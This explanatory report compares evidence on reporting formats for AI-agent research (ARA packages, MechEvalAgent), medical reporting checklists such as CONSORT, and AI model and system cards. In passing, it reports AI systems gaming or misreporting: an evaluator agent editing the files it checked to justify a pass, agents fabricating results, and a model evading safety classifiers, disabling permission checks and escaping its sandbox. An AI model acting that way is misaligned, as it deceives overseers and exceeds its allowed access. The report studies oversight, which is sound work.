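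### More information or better arrangement?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether agents understand and reproduce research better from an ARA than from a paper and its code. To test understanding, they wrote 450 questions about 30 pieces of research. A fresh copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question from one format or the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers as right, partly right or wrong. Agents scored 93.7% with the ARA and 72.4% with the paper and code.

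However, the two groups of agents didn't have the same information. For the 23 PaperBench papers, the compiler could draw on the experts' lists of requirements, which include settings that the papers omit. The other seven pieces of research were tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended AI engineering problems. These tasks have no published papers, so a language model wrote one for each official solution. Their ARAs also drew on logs of earlier agents' failed attempts. The results by type of question show how much this difference in information matters. The last column gives the rounded number of points that each type adds to the overall gap.

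| Type of question | Questions | ARA | Paper and code | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main content of a real paper | 230 | 96.7% | 89.8% | 3.5 |
| Main content of an RE-Bench task | 70 | 92.1% | 51.4% | 6.3 |
| Settings and details of a real paper | 115 | 92.6% | 67.8% | 6.3 |
| Failed approaches in an RE-Bench task | 35 | 81.4% | 15.7% | 5.1 |
| All | 450 | 93.7% | 72.4% | 21.3 |

The first row is the fairest comparison, because the paper contained the answers to those questions. The ARA's advantage there is about 7 points, and it accounts for only a sixth of the overall gap. The second row is much less fair to the conventional format, because the AI-written papers omitted a lot of technical detail. The last row mostly confirms that an agent can't answer questions about failures if it wasn't given any information about them.

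A seven-point gain is substantial when agents already score 90% with the paper, since it removes about two-thirds of the errors. Agents also used 12% fewer tokens per question, not counting the tokens used to build the package. The cause of the gain is less clear. Half of the original pool of questions came from a model that had read the ARA, which may have slightly favoured the ARA. And no agent received the same content as a well-written plain-text document, so the benefit might come from tidy text rather than the four layers.

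Checkers also benefit if a required settings file makes researchers write down their settings. But a thorough appendix would provide much of the same benefit, so these results support recording more information better than they support using this particular format.

The reproduction test has a similar problem. For each of 15 papers, two agents attempted the same ten tasks, one using the ARA and the other using the paper and its original code. A judge that wasn't told which format each agent had used marked the work against the experts' requirements, with harder tasks counting for more. Agents scored 64.4% with the ARA and 57.4% with the paper, and the gap was widest on the hardest tasks. But the compiler had been given the experts' requirements for each paper, and the judge marked the tasks against requirements from the same lists. The ARAs were therefore written with knowledge of the marking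 criteria, though the team did hide the expected numerical results.

The statistics are also weaker than Liu and colleagues report. Their scores for individual papers average 61.6% and 56.0%, a gap of 5.6 points instead of the reported 7. The headline figures may pool all the tasks instead of averaging over papers, which would explain the discrepancy. They count eight wins for the ARA, five ties and two losses, but one of the wins is a loss in their own table (33.0% against 38.8%). For eight wins and two losses, they report a p-value of 0.039, but the usual two-sided calculation gives 0.11. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the formats were equally good. They also report 0.028 from a test that accounts for the size of each difference, but that test gives about 0.1 on the table's figures.

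Each paper had only one run per format, so a few lucky or unlucky runs can make a big difference to the results. On one paper, the agent with the conventional material struggled with the original software environment and made only three training attempts before its budget ran out. The agent with the ARA rewrote the code for another environment and trained 17 models. The difference might come from better documentation or just from a better early decision.

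The judge also looked for fabricated results and found them in one of 15 ARA runs and two of 15 conventional runs. In the ARA case, the agent reported exactly the same accuracy for every configuration. Liu and colleagues suggest that structured packages generally give agents enough grounding to prevent fabrication, but these counts are no evidence of a difference between the two formats.

Liu and colleagues' project log is an example of how a package can help a checker. According to one entry, an agent completed only one of ten reproduction tasks with the first version of a package, which contained simplified code, but completed all ten with a second version that contained real code. The team therefore revised at least one package after seeing how an agent performed with it, which makes the comparison less independent. Their description of the experiment doesn't mention the revision, and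 a checker would find it hard to discover from a normal paper.

### Plan, code, walkthrough and report

In February 2026, two months before ARA, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues proposed a simpler package in *The Story is Not the Science*. Each study comes with a plan, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and a report that links its claims to evidence. They tried this in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers explain a model's behaviour by identifying the internal parts responsible for it.

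Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, is a group of agents that use different parts of the package. One compares the plan with the code, to catch a researcher who switched methods without saying so. Another runs the code and looks for errors. A third tries to repeat the study using everything except the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent then compares its results with the originals. The evaluator also tests whether the findings apply to a new model or new data. The agents record their verdicts on a checklist of pass-or-fail items.

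Bai and colleagues evaluated 30 studies. Ten were published projects by human researchers. AI agents produced the other 20, half by repeating known research and half by investigating open questions. Human experts filled in the same checklist and reran the code, averaging 2.2 hours per study. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour for the AI-produced studies and about an hour for the human ones. Its answers matched the experts' on over 80% of the items. It detected 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported another 51 that the experts hadn't.

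In one study, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a simplified circuit and the full model. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it repeated the experiment, because the research agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so. The human expert had found no problem. In another study, the expert complained that the agent had switched models without justification, but the agent's code switches models only if the first one fails to load. The experts also found errors that MechEvalAgent missed, such as an average that actually came from a single task.

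The human evidence in this comparison is limited. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them assessed each study, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. The same three people gave MechEvalAgent's explanations more than 4.7 out of 5. The number of extra problems is also uncertain, since averages in the paper's appendix imply about 137 rather than 51. MechEvalAgent also marked an item as failed if any of its three runs did, which would inflate the count. Some of the extra failures may be matters of interpretation. For example, MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed only 30–40% of the time about whether code was redundant.

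To find out whether the code mattered, Bai and colleagues tested one version of the evaluator that could read only the report and another that could read everything but couldn't run any code. Average agreement with the experts fell to about 45%. This is good evidence that a package should include code that runs, but the restricted versions went wrong mainly by marking too many items as failed. Some items ask whether the code runs or whether a result can be repeated, which an evaluator can't answer without trying it. The restricted versions might have disagreed with the experts less if they had been able to answer "can't tell".

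The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the standard format, because no evaluator received the same code and data in an ordinary, disorganised folder. The closest comparison is with the human projects, which had no plan files, so the team extracted plans from the papers. MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on 80.5% of items for these projects, and on the same percentage for the agents' open-ended studies, which used the standard format from the start.

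The four required parts also did not ensure that a study contained what a checker needed. None of the 20 AI-produced studies gave a proper measure of uncertainty for its main results, while six of the ten human projects did. This measure was on the checklist, but the package had no required place for it.

A package also needs protection from its checkers. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so it could justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted the agent's access to the files and tracked every change.

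### Packages that experts can't read

Liu and colleagues describe the ARA as "a research object designed not to be read, but to be operated". To save tokens, its text omits the linking phrases that people use to follow an argument. This could make oversight harder, because an expert might have all the relevant files and still not understand what the agent did.

An entry in the team's own exploration graph has the title "Trimming src/ alone does not recover Cat C from enrichment regression". This means that agents became worse at answering questions about failed approaches after the team added material to the packages, and that removing some code didn't solve the problem. The finding is important for anyone designing a package because, according to the entry, as few as 200 extra lines were enough to hide the record of failures from an agent. The title is about as opaque as the one from Arcadia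 Impact's backdoor run, but a patient reader can work out what it means from the required fields below it, which give a hypothesis, a description of the failure and a lesson.

There is little evidence on whether experts find such packages usable. In Liu and colleagues' tests of understanding and reproduction, AI agents used the packages and an AI judge marked the results. In He and colleagues' study, AI agents also reviewed the declarations, and the only people who reviewed any finding were the authors who confirmed the errors in their own papers. Bai and colleagues asked people to check research but didn't compare their results with and without the standard package.

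Liu and colleagues expect people to read an ARA through an agent, which would turn it into a paper, slides or a conversation to suit each reader. Overseers would then be relying on an AI's summary again. The compiler swapped headers and lost hedges when it converted research into ARAs, and an agent could make similar mistakes when converting an ARA for readers. Unlike with an ordinary summary, though, a suspicious reader could check the agent's version against a fixed record.

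Archivists call such a package a research object, and older standards such as RO-Crate already bundle data and code for storage. The package could also open with an inspection card, a one-page summary for human readers. For the invented study, the card might show that C02 states a 20% reduction, that the evidence gives 16%, that the report omits five of the eleven runs, and that no person has reviewed the code. A program should copy these entries from the package and the test results, because a card that a model wrote freely could be as selective as any other report. Each line would also need a link to the underlying file, which the expert would have to be able to understand.

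## Do reporting checklists such as CONSORT improve research reports?

Most of the authors and checkers in those experiments were AI agents. People in medicine have been asked to use standard forms for much longer, and several journals have tested the forms in randomised trials. The forms come from reporting guidelines, which are agreed lists of what a report of a given kind of study must state. The best-known guideline is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), for trials that assign participants to treatments at random.

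### What CONSORT requires

An international group of trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors published the first CONSORT checklist in 1996, because trial reports often omitted facts that readers needed to judge them. Douglas Altman, a statistician who helped lead the work, wrote that year that "readers should not have to infer what was probably done". Many reports still omitted such facts ten years later. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, cite a sample of 616 trials from December 2006, in which 47% of the reports didn't define the main outcome, 66% didn't explain how the researchers produced the random order of treatments, and 75% didn't explain how they concealed it.

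CONSORT covers, for example, allocation concealment, which means hiding the order of treatment assignments. Suppose a trial compares a new drug with a standard one, using a random list of assignments. If the doctor who recruits patients can see the list, they know which drug the next patient will get. A doctor who hopes the new drug will succeed might hold back a very sick patient until the standard drug comes up, perhaps without quite meaning to. The patients on the new drug would then be healthier from the start, and the drug would look better than it is, even though the list was random.

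To prevent this, researchers keep each assignment secret until the patient has joined the trial, a practice called allocation concealment. Blinding is a separate precaution that keeps the treatment secret afterwards. Allocation concealment is always possible, even when blinding isn't. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), trials with inadequate or unclear concealment produce larger estimates of treatment effects than trials that report adequate concealment.

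Item 18 of the current checklist requires authors to describe the mechanism they used to assign patients and any steps they took to conceal the order of assignments. The bare statement "allocation was concealed" would not be enough. In one example that Hopewell and colleagues recommend, the researchers put each assignment card in a numbered, opaque, sealed envelope. They lined the envelopes with foil so that nobody could read the card by holding the envelope up to a bright light. Carbon paper inside copied the patient's name from the envelope onto the card, and a second researcher watched video recordings to confirm that the envelopes were still sealed when somebody wrote the names on them. With this much detail, a reader who doubts the trial can look for a weakness in the procedure.

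Few trial reports are nearly this detailed. In an evaluation of over 176,000 trials, the share that reported allocation concealment rose from 5.1% in 1966–90 to only 19.3% in 2010–18. Omitting it from the report doesn't prove that a trial was badly run, since the protocols of some trials show that the researchers concealed the order without reporting it. But a reader who has only the report can't tell these trials from the badly run ones.

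Researchers could satisfy item 18 without concealing anything, by admitting that the recruiting doctor kept the list in a desk drawer. Readers would then know not to trust the result. The rest of CONSORT also covers only what researchers report. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain that it contains no recommendations for designing or running a trial, and that authors may put the required information anywhere in the article. Researchers can choose any question, treatment and outcome. They can also change the trial after it has started, as long as they report important changes and the reasons for them. The checklist probably has some influence on design anyway, because researchers who know they will have to describe their concealment method have a reason to use a good one.

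The 2025 revision of CONSORT followed a survey of 317 people and a meeting of 30 experts. It added seven items, rewrote three and removed one, leaving 30 items on the checklist. A new section on open science covers the trial's registration, its protocol and analysis plan, data and code sharing, and conflicts of interest. Several changes make it easier to compare what researchers planned with what they did. Authors must now say where readers can find the analysis plan, identify outcomes and analyses that weren't in the plan, and describe how they actually delivered the treatment.

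One list can't suit every trial, though. CONSORT has extensions for at least eleven other designs, such as cluster trials, which randomise whole groups like schools instead of individuals. Other extensions cover particular treatments and outcomes. Authors have to work out which checklists apply to their trial, and they often get this wrong.

### Journals that endorse a guideline

Hundreds of journals endorse CONSORT, and the trial reports they publish tend to be more complete than those in other journals. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Across the 29 evaluations that compared endorsing journals with others, reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, although only five of these differences were statistically significant at the review's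 strict 1% level. Reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61).

This doesn't show that endorsement caused the difference. None of the evaluations assigned journals at random, and a journal that endorses CONSORT may also have more careful editors or attract better-trained authors. Three of the review's five authors lead the CONSORT group, but they point out this weakness themselves. Endorsement can also mean little in practice, because a journal counts as an endorser if it merely recommends CONSORT in its instructions to authors. In kidney medicine, *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* cites a survey of 62 journals, of which only 17.7% required authors to follow CONSORT.

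Animal research has a similar guideline, ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments), which dates from 2010. In *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues (2018) scored 236 papers on animal welfare, anaesthesia and pain relief. The papers were published before and after 2010, in five journals that supported ARRIVE and two that didn't.

| Average share of items fully reported | 2009 | 2015 |
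|---|---|---|
| Journals that supported ARRIVE | 55.3% | 60.5% |
| Journals that did not | 51.8% | 60.2% |

The first row shows a statistically significant improvement, but the other two journals improved by slightly more, so the first row alone doesn't show that the journals' policy worked. With only seven journals, the study can't rule out a modest effect. It also tests the journals' support for ARRIVE rather than the guideline itself, since authors could have read ARRIVE wherever they published. Still, it shows how easily readers could mistake a general improvement in reporting for the effect of a checklist.

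### Asking authors for a completed form

A randomised trial avoids this problem. The largest was IICARus, reported in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019). It randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups. One group went through the usual process. In the other, the journal asked authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page on which they had dealt with each item. Nobody compared the answers with the manuscript, and if no checklist arrived, the journal asked once more and then let the manuscript through.

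The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the usual process and 332 from the checklist group. (The abstract gives the total as 762, but the full text and group sizes show that this is an error.) Trained reviewers who didn't know which group a paper came from scored it on 38 requirements. No paper in either group met all of them. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant requirements under the usual process and 39.5% with the checklist, a difference of about one requirement. The only statistically significant improvement was in the share of papers that described the animals' living conditions, such as temperature, lighting and food, which rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. Requesting the checklist also increased the median time in the editorial office from six days to nine.

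Authors completed the checklist for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, and the results for these papers alone are much the same. Most authors therefore filled in a list of 38 requirements and submitted a paper that met about 15 of them.

The trial may slightly understate the benefit. Its main test was very demanding, since a paper had to meet all 38 requirements, and the reviewers didn't always agree on the answers. They agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether authors had specified their unit of analysis. Papers in the checklist group met 29 of the 38 requirements more often than the other papers, six less often and three equally often. The share that reported whether the researchers had assigned animals to groups at random rose from 29.1% to 41.5%, although Hair and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test it statistically. Most of the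 other gains were only a few percentage points. Reporting of living conditions may have improved most because authors can easily look up and add the temperature of a room, whereas authors who didn't blind their experiment would have to admit it.

The WebCONSORT trial tested a version of the form meant to be easier to use. Hopewell and colleagues recruited 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but didn't require a completed checklist. When these journals asked authors to revise a trial report, they directed them to a website. About half of the authors, chosen at random, got a checklist tailored to their trial's design, and the rest got only a tool for drawing a diagram of how participants moved through the trial. The revised papers reported 51% of the most important items with the checklist and 47% without it, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10).

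The researchers had to exclude 39% of the manuscripts, mostly because they weren't reports of randomised trials, although the journals had clear instructions to include only those. This made the result less precise than planned, but the confidence interval still excludes the 15-point improvement that the trial was designed to detect. The researchers don't know how many authors submitted the checklist.

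Reminding peer reviewers of checklist items doesn't seem to help much either. In one trial in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, the reviewers of about half of 243 manuscripts received a reminder of ten CONSORT items. The papers reported 69.3% of the items adequately with the reminder and 66.6% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

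### Forms that don't match the papers

Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) studied how authors can complete a checklist and still leave so much out of their papers. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, they randomly chose 12 published trials from three journals that require a completed CONSORT checklist and publish it with the paper. Six of the trials needed an extension of the checklist, which none of their authors had used. For the other six, which had the right form, the researchers checked six important items in both the checklist and the paper. Only one paper was fully consistent with its checklist.

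In one case, the authors had ticked off allocation concealment, and they may well have believed they had reported it. They wrote that they made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and that "a card was picked blindly for each participant". A reader can learn from this that chance was involved, but not who picked the card, when, or what stopped them from picking again.

Twelve papers are far too few to estimate how common such mismatches are, and the grading was strict. An item counted as only partly consistent if the information was in a different part of the paper than the checklist said. But the study helps explain the IICARus results. Blanco and colleagues suggest that authors misread the items or don't realise how much detail the items require, and that editors and reviewers may see a completed form and wrongly assume the paper is complete. If so, a checklist could make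 oversight slightly worse by giving them a reason not to check the paper itself.

### Having an expert check the answers

In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) studied 24 *BMJ Open* manuscripts whose authors had all submitted a CONSORT checklist. Before peer review, these manuscripts adequately reported fewer than five of eight core items on average.

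In a randomly chosen half of the manuscripts, a PhD student who knew CONSORT well checked what the authors had written about each of the eight checklist items. For each one, he wrote a report asking for any missing information, with an example of a good answer to each request. For instance, he asked one team to say exactly who was blinded, instead of just calling the trial "double-blind". The editor sent the report to the authors with the usual reviews.

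After revision, manuscripts averaged 7.01 out of 8 with the expert's report and 5.68 without it. The difference was 1.43 items after adjusting for starting scores. Of the nine manuscripts that went back to their authors with the expert's requests, six reached the maximum score and two others improved. Of the nine that went back without the requests, three improved slightly, mostly because an ordinary peer reviewer had asked about the same thing.

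The four trials measured different items, so their scores aren't comparable across rows, but the differences give a rough idea of scale.

| Trial | What the journals did | Papers | Items reported without it | Items reported with it | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | Asked authors for a completed checklist | 672 | 36.8% | 39.5% | 2.7 points (not given) |
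| Hopewell and colleagues | Gave authors a tailored checklist | 197 | 47% | 51% | 4 points (−2 to 10) |
| *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* | Reminded peer reviewers of ten items | 243 | 66.6% | 69.3% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Blanco and colleagues | Had an expert check eight items and request what was missing | 24 | 71% | 88% | 18 points (4 to 32), adjusted |

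The last result is the most encouraging but also the least certain. It comes from one expert at one journal. The journal rejected six of the 24 manuscripts after review, so these had no revised version to score. The researchers treated rejecting a badly reported trial as a kind of success and recorded each rejected manuscript's improvement as eight minus its starting score. Leaving out the rejected manuscripts raises the difference to 1.75 items. The difference disappears under the worst-case assumption, which gives no improvement to the three rejected manuscripts that had the expert's report and perfect scores to the three that didn't. That assumption is very unlikely, since none of the nine revised manuscripts without the report improved to a perfect score.

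If a journal asks only for a completed checklist, authors can submit one without changing the paper. The reminder to peer reviewers had the same weakness, because nobody checked whether they had looked for the ten items. In the *BMJ Open* trial, by contrast, the editor who would decide on the paper sent its authors a letter naming the missing facts.

However, the trial doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The expert dealt with eight items instead of ARRIVE's 38 and made specific requests with examples, and any of these features might have helped. The *Nature* journals' checklist may have worked better than *PLOS ONE*'s, but its effect is also hard to isolate. The journals made it compulsory during revision in 2013, and Hair and colleagues cite findings that reporting then improved more than at comparable journals. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* also found that *Nature*'s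 average score on an automated measure of rigour rose by nearly two points over a few years. But *Nature* was pressing its authors to be more rigorous at the same time, so the checklist may not have caused the improvement.

A form may also work without an expert if people have to write the report through it. The COBWEB tool has text boxes for CONSORT items and turns the completed boxes into a document. Blanco and colleagues describe the improvement in a randomised trial of the tool as moderate, and Hopewell and colleagues noted that it still needed testing in a real-world setting. One clear advantage over a separate checklist is that an empty box leaves a gap in the report itself.

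Checking is slow. The expert took an average of 87 minutes to check eight items in each manuscript. Gusev and Bernal Neira's coding agents produced material for 45 papers in a few weeks, and at 87 minutes each, a person would need about 65 hours to check all the papers. This would show only whether the papers contained the required information, not whether it was true.

### A guideline for research that uses AI

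Machine learning has its own checklists for papers, but research in which AI does part of the work raises further questions, such as who checked the AI's output. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) proposes a guideline for systematic reviews, in which researchers find, select and combine the existing studies on a question. It treats AI as an assistant to the human reviewers, not as an independent researcher.

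Its two main instruments are a reporting checklist and a table of tests that each use of AI must pass before its output can affect the review. Besides the usual items for a review, the checklist covers what readers need to know about the AI's part in it, including the model and version, the prompts, and the rules for people to overrule the AI.

If an AI helps to write the search terms for a review, for example, the checklist requires the team to publish the prompt and state whether anyone reviewed the search. The table requires the team to list relevant studies it already knows about and check whether the search finds them. A search that misses known studies has failed, however well the team has documented it. A person must also check every value that goes into the statistical analysis against its source. If the model, the prompt or the selection criteria change, the team has to repeat its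 tests, because a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

This is a better design than a reporting checklist alone, because it calls for evidence that the AI did the job properly. But Moghaddam and Alipour developed it from the literature and interviews with 21 specialists, and they haven't tested whether it improves reviews. A team could also fill in the table carelessly, as authors do with CONSORT. Almost every step needs a person's approval, which is reasonable for one review but would be a serious bottleneck for a group of agents producing dozens.

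### What changes when the author is an agent

Some of the problems with checklists come from the limits of human authors. Hopewell and colleagues suspect that their tailored checklist had too many items and overwhelmed people, and Hair and colleagues recommend concentrating on a few important items. An agent can easily fill in a hundred fields and read the official explanation of each one first. It should also be less likely than a busy researcher to overlook an extension. But the people who read the form have no more time than before, so there is still good reason to keep it short.

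A completed form is also weaker evidence when it is so easy to fill in. A researcher who fills in 38 items has at least spent some time thinking about them, but an agent can generate 38 confident answers without going back to the experiment. Giving agents explicit requirements hasn't been enough so far, since no submission in Lee and colleagues' study met all of them.

Specific requests may also work with AI agents. Liu and colleagues' compiling agent, for example, soon corrected its packages after a script flagged the gaps. An AI checker could probably do much of the expert's work as well. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a study in which a version of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, judged systematic reviews on a 27-item checklist with 96.5% accuracy.

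But the *BMJ Open* trial measured whether information was present, and nobody checked whether the authors' new sentences were true. This may be acceptable for human authors, who can usually remember or look up how they concealed the allocation if an editor asks, and who could end their careers by inventing an answer. An agent may no longer have the relevant part of its work in its context, and may respond with a plausible sentence. Lee and colleagues' agents often reported work they hadn't completed. Repeated requests for missing information could therefore turn an incomplete report into a complete but false one. To avoid this, a journal or overseer would have to accept "not done" as a full answer, as CONSORT does, and check every other answer against the logs.

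Asking for a mechanism, as CONSORT does, could make that comparison easier. In the invented study, the agent shouldn't see the 1,000 test questions before it has finished training, for much the same reason that a recruiting doctor shouldn't see the list of assignments. If a form asks "Were the test questions kept separate?", it is easy to just answer "yes". A better form would ask where the questions were stored, who or what could open the file, and when the agent first read it. If the agent answers that it first opened the file after the last training run, a reviewer can check that against the scaffold's access log.

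## What have model cards and machine-learning checklists achieved?

Machine learning has had its own reporting form since 2018, when Mitchell, Wu and colleagues asked developers, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, to publish a model card with every model they release. The card states the model's intended uses, evaluation results and limits in one or two pages. Conferences have since added checklists for papers, and regulators have begun to write forms too. Most of the evidence about these forms comes from audits that count what developers disclose. Such audits can show which parts of a form developers leave empty, but rarely whether they would have disclosed less without it.

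### From two pages to 210

The proposal followed the discovery of a failure that no reporting form covered. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face-recognition systems couldn't detect her face. She and others then showed that such systems had higher error rates for some groups, including darker-skinned women. A single average score can hide these differences, so Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups.

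They also wanted people choosing between models to be able to compare them, which requires every card to cover the same things. But the template was never very strict. Developers could adapt its nine sections, and the one on training data came with the warning that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice".

AI companies now publish much longer documents, usually called system cards, with their most capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It came out in September and has 210 pages, including a four-page executive summary. The table compares the card with the original template.

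| Original section | What it asks for | Anthropic's September 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence | Developer, date and version; no size or architecture in the introduction |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses to avoid | A short reference to a separate usage policy |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | No single section; includes tests of social bias and of different languages |
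| Metrics | Performance measures and decision thresholds | Separate measures for each evaluation |
| Evaluation data | Datasets, and reasons for choosing them | Separate descriptions for each evaluation |
| Training data | The same detail as for evaluation data, if possible | Under a page, without amounts or proportions |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Results of dozens of evaluations, arranged by type of risk or ability |
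| Ethical considerations | Ethical issues that the model raises | Chapters on safeguards, the safety of agents, alignment and model welfare |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | Spread through the card, with a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is |

The card still identifies the model and reports test results, but most of it covers subjects that the template doesn't name. It has 49 pages on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and 27 on the model's apparent welfare. The account of training lists broad sources, such as public web pages and text generated by other models, and little else. *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai news item about an earlier release, Claude Mythos 5, lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's November card in *Fable and Mythos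 5.2* and found no meaningful change in the training section.

A developer can therefore leave one section almost empty while the rest of the document grows a hundredfold. The original template partly permits this, since Mitchell and colleagues said the model details section shouldn't force companies to reveal proprietary techniques.

### Room for surprises

The extra length is useful because some of it reports behaviour that nobody could have listed in advance. Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. An external testing partner saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure"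 than other recent Claude models.

A developer using the 2018 template could have reported all this under "Caveats and Recommendations", but nothing there would have prompted anyone to look for it. Anthropic's card has a section for the incident in external testing and another for "concerning or surprising behavior at the model's own initiative". In the second section, developers can report surprises of any kind. If the same kind keeps turning up, it can get its own field later, much as Buolamwini's discovery helped lead to a field for results by group.

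Long narratives are harder to compare, though, even when they come from the same company. Anthropic's September and November cards kept the same numbering for the main chapters, but within the alignment chapter, the September card covers pilot use before cheating in training, and the November card reverses the order. A reader can find the matching sections with a search, but it is harder to know whether two companies' scores came from the same test under the same conditions. Anthropic generally takes its figures for competitors' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, and runs the tests itself only in some cases.

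Long documents also have more room for errors. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, and two days later it corrected figures in three sections where it had named the wrong model. It listed the corrections at the front, which at least lets readers see what changed.

Google DeepMind has kept closer to the original headings. Its cards have fields for intended usage, known limitations and acceptable usage, so readers can find the same entries in each. But the entries can be nearly useless. According to the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, the model may have the general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations, and may sometimes be slow. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) The first warning would fit almost any language model.

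Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) lists no limitations and refers the reader to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. The card that Google DeepMind (2026) published in July for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots, refers the reader to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These references avoid repeating the many limitations that related models share, but a model that helps robots interpret their surroundings probably has some of its own, and a reader would look for them in the limitations section. An audit that only checked for the heading would count that section as complete.

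Companies can also publish cards late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without one, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to publish models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson called the card "forthcoming" on 2 April, and that it still hadn't appeared a week later. The omission was easy to notice because model cards have a standard form, so people knew what was missing.

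### Which sections stay empty

The largest audit of model cards covers Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card (the paper gives 44.2%, which doesn't match its own counts). The models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads.

The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

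| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model, which they already knew and had little reason to hide. They were much less likely to report how well it worked or where it failed. Liang and colleagues sorted sentences by topic and found performance results in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Both methods are crude, and developers may have put results under other headings, but the gap between reporting on training and on evaluation is too large for that to explain all of it.

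Software filled in most of the environmental sections, which are the ones most often left empty. Of the 639 that the researchers found, 542 (about 85%) matched a template from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that train a model and write part of its card. Such tools would help much less with the limitations section, which a person has to think about.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether detailed cards increase downloads. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase for the models with new cards. This gives developers a selfish reason to write a card, but downloads don't show whether users understood a model better or avoided using it for the wrong purpose.

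A smaller audit suggests that technical documentation has improved. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% covered unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand the way the model reaches its outputs. The two audits used different categories and selections of cards, so the difference between 15% and over 90% for evaluation doesn't measure a change over time. In both audits, though, developers described how a model works better than they described when not to rely on it.

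### Asking every company the same hundred questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies instead of model cards. Researchers at Stanford and other universities ask each company 100 yes-or-no questions about its main model and award one point for each satisfactory disclosure. Two researchers score every answer independently, and in the latest edition they agreed 89% of the time before discussing their differences. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the 13 companies they scored averaged 41 points. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

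Because the questions are the same for everyone, the index allows comparisons that are difficult with free-form system cards. This table covers Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, all of which now have successors.

| Topic | Average of 13 companies | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Release of the model | 69% | 75% | 88% | 63% |
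| Capabilities | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Basic information about the model | 38% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Computing power for training | 26% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Data on how people use the model | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Properties of the training data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

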